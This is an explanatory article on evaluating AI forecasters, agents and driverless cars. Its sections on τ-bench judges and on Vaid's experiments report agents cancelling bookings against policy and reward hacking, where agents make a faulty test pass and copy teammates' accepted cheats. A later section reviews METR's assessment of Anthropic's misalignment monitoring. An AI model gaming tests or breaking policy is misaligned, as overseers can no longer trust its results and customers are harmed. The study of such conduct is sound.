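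The average is better evidence than the 91 separate tests, because a single run would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to be statistically significant. One run per model is also too few to rank most of the models. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

These results show that a model can recall a period without profiting from it. GPT-5.6 Luna recalled a good deal about 2022 when Wang asked it directly, but it earned no significant alpha that year, even with real names. A memory test can therefore show that leakage is possible, but it can't measure how much leakage raised a return. The six models were small or mid-sized, so stronger ones might trade better, make better use of what they recall, or both.

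### Forecasting events that have not happened

Live tests prevent leaked outcomes because the outcomes do not exist yet. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions about events up to May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast, and did the same for ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals did not answer. Choosing the bots on separate questions avoids the selection problem that affects backtests.

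Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals since 2024. Zero means that the teams did equally well:

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly better? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
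| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap between the professionals and the bots nearly disappeared within a year. Chance could easily have produced the professionals' lead in summer 2026 (p = 0.935), though this doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been somewhat better. The best individuals were still human in summer, but only four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

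The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another live benchmark, which compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. But live tests allow a different shortcut. Paleka and colleagues warn that a bot on ForecastBench could match the crowd just by looking up the crowd's forecast. They recommend measuring how much a system improves on that forecast, because copying it produces no improvement.

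Live questions may also provide much less evidence than the same number of independent questions, because one event can decide many of them. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions about American policy in 2025 that a forecaster must answer before the 2024 election. In the extreme case, 100 questions might all depend on an election with even odds. A forecaster who answers 50% every time gets a squared error of 0.25. One who answers as if a particular party were certain to win gets either 0 or 1, which averages 0.5, but still beats the first forecaster half the time. If several forecasters do this for different parties, one of them will get the best score. The Metaculus confidence intervals are calculated as if questions were independent, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

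A live test also measures accuracy only under the conditions at the time. The two close contests on Metaculus were both in 2026, so they can't show how bots would compare with professionals during a financial crisis or the first weeks of a pandemic. A backtest can include 2008 and 2020, but a current model's training data covers both. Researchers must therefore choose between a long test period whose outcomes the model may have learned and a short recent one that began after its training data ended.

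Live tests also can't be repeated. Wang points out that a model released next year can never trade live on the days that determined today's rankings. Results also arrive late. Metaculus published its analysis of the spring results, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), in September. By then, newer models had already overtaken GPT-5.1, which ran the best bot that Metaculus itself had entered.

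The forecasts in these contests differ from the conditional ones decision-makers often need, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but asks whether this success extends to conditional ones. If the Democrats lose, nobody can score the forecast of what would have followed their victory.

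## Testing autonomous agents before deployment

An AI agent uses a language model to choose an action, such as running a command or sending a message, and then uses the result to choose the next one. Its actions therefore change the test, whereas a forecasting question stays the same whatever a model answers. If one agent deletes a file at step 3 and another edits it, they face different problems at step 4. A classifier's accuracy is an average over a fixed list of cases, but two agents that start the same task may soon face entirely different cases.

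### What a success rate depends on

An agent's success rate is the share of tasks it completes. It depends on the model and on the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and decides when it must stop. It also depends on the test itself. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collect examples of how much these details can matter:

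| Part of the test | What evaluators found |
|---|---|
| Tools | Errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures in some tests |
| Budget | Cybersecurity agents kept improving as the amount of text they could process grew by orders of magnitude |
| Access to answers | Some web-browsing agents found the benchmark's own dataset online |
| Scoring | A scoring bug on one benchmark understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% |
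| Meaning of success | Maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs |

An agent that completes a task on 90% of attempts has only a 59% chance of completing it five times in a row, if the attempts are independent. A company that handles the same request every day may care more about the second figure. Neither figure measures how bad the failures are. Kirgis and colleagues mention agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

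### Replaying a recorded run

Live runs are slow and expensive, so evaluators often reuse recordings of old ones. *Replay evaluation* scores an agent against a recorded sequence of events, assuming that the agent's actions would not have changed those events. Developers use it to test routers, which save money by sending easy work to a cheap model and hard work to an expensive one. Replay is sound when a router picks a model for a single question, because the question doesn't depend on the choice. But if the router switches models halfway through a task, the rest of the recording still follows from the first model's actions, so it can't show what the second model would have done.

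Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how much this matters by switching models during live runs:

1. One model worked on a software bug until it finished or ran out of steps.
2. Gonuguntla rebuilt the situation at 30% or 70% of the way through, by repeating the recorded commands on a fresh copy of the system.
3. A different model continued from that point.
4. In a control run, the original model continued from the same point.

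The rebuilt situations were almost exact: 99.99% of 11,702 repeated commands returned the recorded status code. The experiment used a small and a large model and took about 900 runs in total. This table gives the average share of the remaining recorded actions that the new run repeated before it first did something different:

| Switch | Same model continues | Other model takes over |
|---|---|---|
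| Small to large, early | 27% | 3% |
| Small to large, late | 63% | 34% |
| Large to small, early | 74% | 8% |
| Large to small, late | 86% | 39% |

After an early upgrade, a replay would score 97% of the remaining steps in situations that never arose. The switch doesn't explain all of this mismatch, because even without one, the small model repeated only 27% of its own recording. Gonuguntla had set both models to always choose their most likely next word, which should make their runs repeatable. The small model still departed from its recording in over 90% of control runs, apparently because of the low-precision arithmetic used to run it. The large model was much more consistent, so the fall from 74% to 8% is the clearest evidence that switching models changes the run.

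The measure is also strict because it compares the exact text of commands. A model that lists the same files with a slightly different command counts as having diverged from the recording, even if nothing else changes. Whether the agent fixes the bug is more important, but the evidence on that is thinner. Switching models changed this outcome in five runs, while it changed in none of the 359 control runs. If such changes were equally likely in both groups, all five would fall among the switched runs about once in 32 experiments. But the five runs involved only three bugs, so one in eight is probably a fairer figure.

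Gonuguntla then tested a replay evaluator that predicted the result of each switch from the second model's own complete run on the same bug. It was right 97% to 100% of the time, but only because almost every run failed. It missed all three successes that followed a switch, and the two successes it predicted didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of those five cases.

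Five decisive cases can't establish how often replay misleads. Both models were small (4 and 14 billion parameters), came from one family and used one scaffold, and they solved between 0% and 3% of the bugs in their original runs. Stronger models might differ just as much in the steps they take and still both fix the bug, and replay would then predict outcomes better than it did here. Gonuguntla says the experiment shows that replay's inputs are invalid, not that replay ranks routers in the wrong order.

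### Why weighting fails for free text

Off-policy evaluation is meant to correct for the difference between the recorded agent and the new one by weighting the recorded runs. It requires overlap, which means the recorded agent must have had some chance of taking the actions the new agent would take. Overlap is hard to get when actions are text, because each wording counts as a separate action. A command that searches a project for the word "timeout" can be written in many ways, and the recorded agent will have given most of the new agent's wordings almost no probability. If the recorded agent always chose its most likely next word, it gave every other wording a probability of zero, so there is no overlap unless the new agent writes exactly the same text.

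Long runs make this worse because the weights multiply. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that the weights for real agents spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. One doubly robust estimate had a magnitude of about 6 × 10²⁰, although the score it estimated can't exceed 1.

The probability that an agent will take an action can be hard to define. In a test of household tasks, one agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1.", which was not a valid command then. The software replaced it with "go to cabinet 1". Several valid commands tied for the most words in common with the agent's text, and the software picked the first. To find the true probability of going to the cabinet, an evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of every text that the software would have converted to that command.

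### Simulating the environment

Liu and colleagues' method, ADWM, avoids weights by training a simulator, or *world model*, on recorded runs and letting the new agent act inside it. The simulator uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data in small steps. It compresses each observation, such as a web page, into 64 numbers. After each action, it generates the numbers for the next observation and passes them to the agent in a form the agent can read. This repeats until the simulator predicts that the task is over. The agent's estimated value is its average predicted score over 32 or 64 simulated runs.

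The simulator picks the next observation o, given the history h and the latest action a, with a probability proportional to

p(o | h) × p(a | o, h)^ω × C(o)^η.

The first factor is larger for observations that usually come next in the recordings, and the second is larger for those that fit the action just taken. The third, C, is larger for observations after which the agent under test would probably take the actions in the simulated future. The exponents ω and η set the strength of the last two factors.

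The third factor is questionable. A real shop's next page depends on what the customer has clicked, not on whether the page suits that customer's later plans. Liu and colleagues argue that a perfect simulator with the right settings would reproduce the new agent's true runs exactly, but their proof omits the recorded agent's action probabilities, so the guarantee doesn't hold in general.

Tests of the method covered question answering, simulated science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. Across six comparisons, the rank correlation between estimated and true scores averaged 0.82. The best of five standard methods averaged 0.48, and the doubly robust estimator averaged −0.15.

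This test was easier than it looks. In each of five of the six comparisons, the simulator ranked five versions of a single agent, which took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. An agent would be expected to do worse the more often it acts at random. According to the published scores, ranking the versions on that assumption alone would have worked at least as well as the simulator in all five comparisons. The sixth comparison is more informative because it mixed versions of two different agents, and the correlation there was 0.81.

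The estimated scores themselves were far too high:

| Test | True score, normal agent | Estimate | True score, fully random agent | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| Science experiments | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| Household tasks | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| Online shopping | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

In the household test, an agent that acted entirely at random never succeeded, but the simulator gave it a score of 0.778. This may be because Liu and colleagues showed the simulator each successful run five times as often as each failure, since successes were rare in the recordings. Errors can also accumulate because each simulated observation becomes part of the history for the next one, and the method has no bound on the total error. Liu and colleagues found no consistent link between how well a simulator predicts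 held-out data and how accurate its estimates are, so an evaluator cannot use those predictions to choose a reliable simulator.

One proposal is to use the simulator to shortlist agents, then test the best few live. This is sensible if the simulator also ranks agents correctly when they differ in more than how often they act at random. A company that needs to know whether an agent will complete 15% or 50% of its tasks would learn little from the simulator's estimates.

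### Whether rankings survive when scores do not

Many buyers only want to know which agent is best. If changes in the test affect all agents about equally, the ranking could be reliable even when the scores are not. Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how often this happens.

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) looked for a cheaper way to rank new agents. Running a typical agent on 50 SWE-bench tasks costs 163 dollars. Ndzomga tested whether an agent's results on some of a benchmark's tasks could predict its score on the whole benchmark, using data from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. Ndzomga chose the tasks without using that agent's results. In some tests, the agent also used a new scaffold or came later than the agents used to choose the tasks.

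The predicted rankings were stable, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.96 in every kind of test. The predicted scores were less stable, explaining 90% of the variation when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time, 65% for new scaffolds and 54% for a random fifth of the agents. The last test had no systematic shift, so part of the decline is probably due to the small size of the held-out groups, which had fewer than ten agents on most of these benchmarks.

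The range of 0.90 to 0.96 is also somewhat optimistic, because it uses the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark. The average across all methods was 0.85 to 0.91. Ndzomga recommends using only tasks that earlier agents solved in 30% to 70% of attempts. A task with pass rate p provides information in proportion to p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%, so a task that every agent fails can't separate good agents from bad ones. This rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%, and its rank correlation averaged 0.94 in the main comparison.

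*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion without running new experiments. Its main example is a competition in which agents from 149 teams answered questions about industrial equipment. The organisers ranked the agents on public tasks and then on hidden ones. For planning, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 among 20 teams, and scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. For carrying out the plans, the correlation was −0.13 among 13 teams. This is weak evidence, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45.

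The two papers measured different things:

| | Ndzomga | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Agents, scaffolds and dates | Tasks |
| Relation between the two sets of tasks | One is part of the other | One is public and the other hidden |
| Could developers adjust their agents to the first set? | Yes, but those tasks also count towards the final score | Yes, and only the hidden tasks count in the second ranking |

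The overlap between the two sets of tasks makes a high correlation much easier to achieve. One of Ndzomga's benchmarks has 89 tasks, and the rule keeps 39 of them. Even if results on different tasks were unrelated, an agent's score on the 39 tasks would have a correlation of about 0.66 with its score on all 89, because the 39 count towards both. The observed correlation of 0.98 is higher than overlap alone would produce, but it doesn't show how the agents would rank on new tasks.

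In the competition rankings, the 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores, so many were tied. Teams could also submit repeatedly and keep their best result, which creates the same selection problem as in backtests. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes one team that submitted 31 planning runs and five execution runs. Among teams that entered both tracks, the correlation between best planning and best execution scores was only 0.41, which was not statistically significant.

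Other evidence from Patel and colleagues suggests that changing the tasks greatly affects agents' results. In one study they cite, correlations between agents' rankings on different benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. In another, an agent's success rate fell from 84% on tasks about bearings to 43% on tasks about motors, and from 81% to 49% when requests were worded vaguely, as a machine operator might word them. Buyers who want to use an agent on their own work are changing the tasks, so these results are more relevant to them than Ndzomga's. Ndzomga's method better suits someone who runs a leaderboard and wants to add new agents cheaply.

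### Errors in scorers and simulated users

Rankings can also go wrong when the scoring software favours some agents over others. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found such an error in a test based on τ-bench, where agents handle requests from simulated customers. The benchmark's scorer runs a reference solution in the same database the agent used to find the correct final state, without undoing the changes. Chen's testing software scored each session again after it had ended. By then, the database already contained the reference solution's changes, so the second scoring largely compared that solution with itself.

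Replaying the agents' recorded actions on a clean database gave the correct results. Replay is appropriate here because it repeats each agent's own actions instead of substituting another agent's. The correction lowered the success rate over 4,320 sessions from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents' scores fell by 24 to 34 points, and a different agent came first. The error came from how Chen's software used the scorer, and the benchmark's own software did not have it. Nobody could have noticed the error from a table of scores alone.

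Deployed services have no reference solution, so many use another language model to read the conversation and judge whether the agent did well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this on 2,160 sessions from a later version of the same benchmark. The judge model gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it saw a session twice. It agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time, so consistency is poor evidence that a judge is right.

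The judge was especially poor at detecting forbidden actions. In 11 of the 120 sessions that people checked, the agent changed the database against company policy, for example by cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, even when it had the policy. A stronger model passed six. When Im gave it the policy, it failed all 11 but also most of the correct sessions.

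A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. The rule had an advantage because it used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was called for. Im also tested safeguards that checked the agent's evidence before each change, but they did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. These checks also blocked valid requests because the summary they received left out facts such as whether the customer had proved their identity.

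Simulated customers are another source of error, because a language model usually plays them. If it forgets a detail or asks for the wrong flight, the agent may fail even if it made no mistake. Kirgis and colleagues read the records of airline sessions in τ-bench and found mistakes by simulated customers as well as errors and ambiguities in the tasks. They conclude that the benchmark had understated by nearly 50% how often leading agents could complete a task five times out of five.

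The customer's language can also matter. In Chen's tests, changing it had no clear effect on overall success, but one agent's rate of session breakdowns changed by a factor of two to ten.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most tests run one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams whose members read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agent sessions, on whether cheating spreads in such teams.

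Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer for that input.

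Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some problems may simply have tempted everyone on the team, which would exaggerate this difference. Vaid therefore also ran experiments that controlled what each agent saw:

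| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| No teammates, but a statement that the system accepts code that passes the tests | 44% |
| One accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments with slightly different set-ups, so small differences mean little. The large differences suggest two causes. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, since the statement about acceptance was enough to make many of them cheat even without teammates. A cheat in the record also shows agents how to pass a test that no correct program can pass, which may explain why many copied even a rejected cheat.

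The effect of seeing an accepted cheat varied between models. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when it had not seen one and 86% of the time when it had. GPT-5.6 Terra's rates were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The record did not label any code as accepted. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. In the networks working on another problem, none of the 3,055 sessions involved cheating, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

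Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

Every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not complete, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so these rates don't estimate how often agents cheat at work. But the experiments show why a company can't predict how many agents will cheat by multiplying a single-agent rate by the number of agents. At a rate of 7%, it would expect about seven of 100 agents to cheat, but nearly all of them might if they could see a cheat that the system had accepted. Vaid recommends letting agents see each other's graded work during tests and, after deployment, accepting code only once it has passed hidden tests.

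## Judging agents once they operate in a changing world

Before deployment, evaluators test an agent on tasks and in settings they choose. Live operation also shows how the agent handles real cases and how people react to it, but every way of collecting this evidence misses some outcomes.

### Testing on live cases

In *shadow operation*, a new system receives live cases and records what it would do, while the existing policy makes the decisions. In a *staged release*, the new system makes the decisions, but at first only for a few users or places. A *randomised comparison* assigns each case to a policy at random.

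| Method | Whose actions take effect | What it reveals | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | The existing policy's | What the new system would do in today's cases | Outcomes where the two disagree, and people's reactions |
| Staged release | The new system's, for a few | Outcomes under the new system at that scale | What would have happened without it, and effects at full scale |
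| Randomised comparison | Both | The average difference between the policies during the trial | The difference under later conditions |

Suppose a support desk runs an agent in shadow on 100 requests. Staff resolve 80 of them, and the agent would have made the same decision as staff on 92. Staff resolved 5 of the other 8, so the agent would have resolved between 75 and 83 requests, depending on how many of those 8 it resolved. This works only if one decision settles each request. In a longer task, the shadow record is useful up to the first disagreement, after which it has the same weakness as a replay.

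A staged release mainly limits damage. A fault that affects one customer in 1,000 will harm about one person in a first stage of 1,000 customers, compared with about 100 in a launch to 100,000. But if the first stage covers one city and complaints rise there, the company can't tell whether the agent or something else caused the rise. A randomised comparison can separate the two if the groups don't affect each other.

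### When the two groups affect each other

Suppose 200 customers want repair appointments each week and only 100 are available. A company randomly gives half of the customers a new booking agent, which is faster than the old one. The new agent books appointments for 70 of its 100 customers, and the old agent books the remaining 30. The trial shows a gain of 40 percentage points. But if every customer had the new agent, there would still be only 100 appointments, so the true gain from switching is zero. Statisticians call this problem *interference*.

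Interference can also hide a difference between agents. Vaid's agents cheated 7% of the time alone and 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. If a trial mixed them with a new agent that always cheats, and all of them could see accepted work, it would show cheating rates of about 94% and 100%. The actual choice is between a company where 7% of agents cheat and one where all of them do.

The usual remedy is a cluster trial, which here means randomising whole cities that don't share appointments. This reduces precision, because ten cities with 200 customers each may provide little more evidence than ten observations. Another option is to alternate the two agents from week to week in one city. That fails if one week's policy affects the next week's results, as it did for the clinic whose antibiotic bred resistance.

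### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The driverless taxi company Waymo has unusually extensive evidence from live operation. Its safety data hub covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

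Nobody observed people driving those miles, so the human figure is an estimate. Waymo builds it in several steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total miles driven from the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.
2. It raises the injury-crash rate to allow for the 32% of such crashes that, by a national estimate, nobody reports to the police.
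3. It reweights the result to match where its own cars drive. If people have two injury crashes per million miles in one district and six in another, and Waymo drives equally in both, the benchmark is four, even if most human driving happens in the safer district.

Without the second step, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) had already used this method when the total was 56.7 million miles, so the method wasn't designed to suit the latest figures.

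The choice of comparator matters more. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar (0.67 and 0.86), but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. Human rates can differ even more between cities for fatal crashes. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) quotes the company's finding that drivers on surface streets in Memphis have fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston.

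The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it the right comparison for measuring how Waymo changes the safety of today's roads, but not for a sober, attentive person deciding whether to drive or take a Waymo. Waymo says it can't calculate a benchmark for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

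The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer of these crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The study relied on mileage from Waymo and crash reports that companies filed, so it checks the method more than the data.

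Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets in these areas. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, so the result may not extend to other roads.

### Freeway construction closures

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Three cars had just entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get around a police traffic break. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures.

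The 82% figure is not evidence about these closures, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has driven few miles. The comparison also counts only crashes, so a car that drives past cones towards a road crew doesn't affect the total unless it hits something. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's statement that no collisions or injuries resulted. The low crash rate can therefore be accurate and the DMV's concern still justified.

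Waymo also stopped freeway rides outside California, where the order doesn't apply. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company called the pause temporary while it evaluates performance, and said that testing with trained specialists would continue. The wider pause was reasonable because the cars elsewhere presumably run much the same software, so a fault found near Burlingame is also evidence about the cars in Phoenix.

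### What a record without failures can show

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

An agent that completes 3,000 tasks without a serious failure therefore has a failure rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Applied to miles instead of tasks, the rule works for the three areas where Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries:

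| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Upper bound on Waymo's rate (per million miles) | Human rate (per million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

All three records show a "100% reduction", but they are not equally good evidence. At the human crash rate, the chance of having no such crash over the same distance is about 15% in Atlanta, about 3% in Austin, and negligible in Los Angeles.

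California's rules for staged release look modest by this standard. Manufacturers must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to deploy. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports a minimum of 50,000 miles per phase for light vehicles. A car that finished one phase without an injury crash could still have an injury-crash rate of up to 60 per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's human benchmark. Showing that the rate is below that benchmark would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash, so the minimum can only catch very bad systems.

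Miles are also the wrong unit for construction closures, because the relevant trial is an encounter with a closure. Suppose a car meets one every 100,000 freeway miles. A million freeway miles would then include only ten trials, and even a perfect record would leave an upper bound of 26%. (At such small numbers, 3/n is slightly too high.)

The trials must also be independent. If three cars running the same software enter the same road closure, they may be repeating a single mistake, whereas three human drivers would have made separate ones. Similarly, 100 cars passing the same closure correctly provide much less evidence than correct passes at 100 different closures.

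### When old trials stop counting

The formula multiplies the same success probability n times, so it applies only while that probability stays the same. A software update can change that probability. If the agent with 3,000 clean tasks receives an update and then completes 100 more, the new version's record gives a bound of 3%, not 0.1%.

Waymo pools data from all its software releases. It argues that dividing the miles by release would leave too few for firm conclusions, that recent miles dominate the total anyway, and that studies of other safety technologies even pool data from different manufacturers. Pooling makes sense for measuring the company's overall effect on safety so far, but it can hide a worse release. If one release doubled the injury-crash rate for 5 million miles, it would add about three crashes to roughly 180, and the pooled rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.68. Waymo accepts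 that the pooled figure can't be used to approve a new release, and says it evaluates each one separately before deployment.

Starting again from zero after every small update would be too strict. Shadow operation can show how much of the old evidence still applies. Let q be the share of cases in which the new version acts differently from the old one. The new version can fail only where the old one would also have failed or where the two differ, so

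new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + q.

If the versions act identically in 10,000 live cases, q is below about 0.03%, and the new version's failure rate is below about 0.13%. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90%. If the versions differ in 2% of cases, the bound on the new version's failure rate rises to 2.1%, and the company should test the cases where they differ. Again, this works only when one decision settles a case.

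When a self-driving service moves to a new area, its software stays the same but the situations it faces change. Its old record applies only to situations that the two areas share, and the human benchmark changes too. California's permits reflect this by specifying where a company may operate and with which vehicles. Waymo, for example, sent the state's utilities regulator a new map of its approved operating area and asked the regulator to update its own approval.

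Corrections made after a failure also need to be tested in new trials. The measures that followed the May incidents did not prevent those in November. To show with 95% confidence that its cars now enter fewer than 1% of closures, Waymo would need cars running the corrected software to encounter about 300 different closures in a row without entering one.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

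A more capable model can also make earlier evidence irrelevant. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined one of these reports in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed the risk was low as of July 2026.

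METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

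METR's earlier conclusions also relied partly on the models' limited capabilities. METR (2025) gave limited capability as one reason for thinking that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate, and relied partly on later evidence that the model couldn't do such research in key fields.

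A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its aims, so inability is a good reason for confidence while it lasts. But it provides no evidence about a model that can carry out such a plan. If five successive models cause no catastrophe because none of them is able to, it would be a mistake to count them as five successes for alignment training, since none of them tested whether the training would hold in a model that could cause one.

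Live operation provides some further evidence. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) says it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capabilities. That record makes frequent failures unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about rare, high-stakes situations and provides no direct evidence about the next model.

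### Deciding that a validation has expired

A company can detect some of the changes that cause an accuracy claim to expire without using statistics. It knows immediately when it has updated the software, entered a new area or switched to a more capable model, and it can list these events in advance. It needs a statistical alarm to detect gradual change.

Suppose a booking agent normally makes two serious errors a week, and the company investigates whenever it counts seven or more in a week. Chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every four years. If the error rate doubles, it will take nine weeks on average to trigger one. Lowering the threshold to five would cut this to about three weeks, but would cause a false alarm every four or five months.

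Delayed outcomes add to the wait. If customers take eight weeks to discover an error, the nine weeks become 17, and the agent makes about 68 serious errors in that time instead of 34. The company can look for earlier signs, such as staff overruling the agent more often or more unfamiliar requests, but these don't measure how much performance has changed.

After an alarm, the company must decide what to do with the model. Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, compare three options for models whose predictions feed into a statistical estimate. *Retaining* the model costs nothing extra but assumes that conditions have not changed. *Recalibrating* uses a few new outcomes to correct its predictions. *Refitting* trains it again on new data, which costs the most. They score each option by

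U = −E[MSE] − (λ/2) × risk − (θ/2) × ambiguity.

MSE is the squared error of the final estimate, given the budget left after any retraining. Risk is the variance of that error due to sampling. Ambiguity is the variance from not knowing how far the old model has decayed, and it counts against recalibrating. The weights λ and θ reflect how much the user dislikes each kind of uncertainty. A user with no firm preferences can set them so that the rule recommends a change less than 5% of the time just after training, when there should be no drift.

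One example is an imaginary data centre in New South Wales that uses real electricity records to estimate how demand relates to price. In 1997 the state joined its grid to Victoria's, and the old estimate's error rose from 0.186 to 0.903. The rule recommended recalibrating before the change and refitting after it. Over the following month, the actual errors averaged 1.37 for retaining the old estimate, 0.73 for recalibrating it and 0.08 for refitting it.

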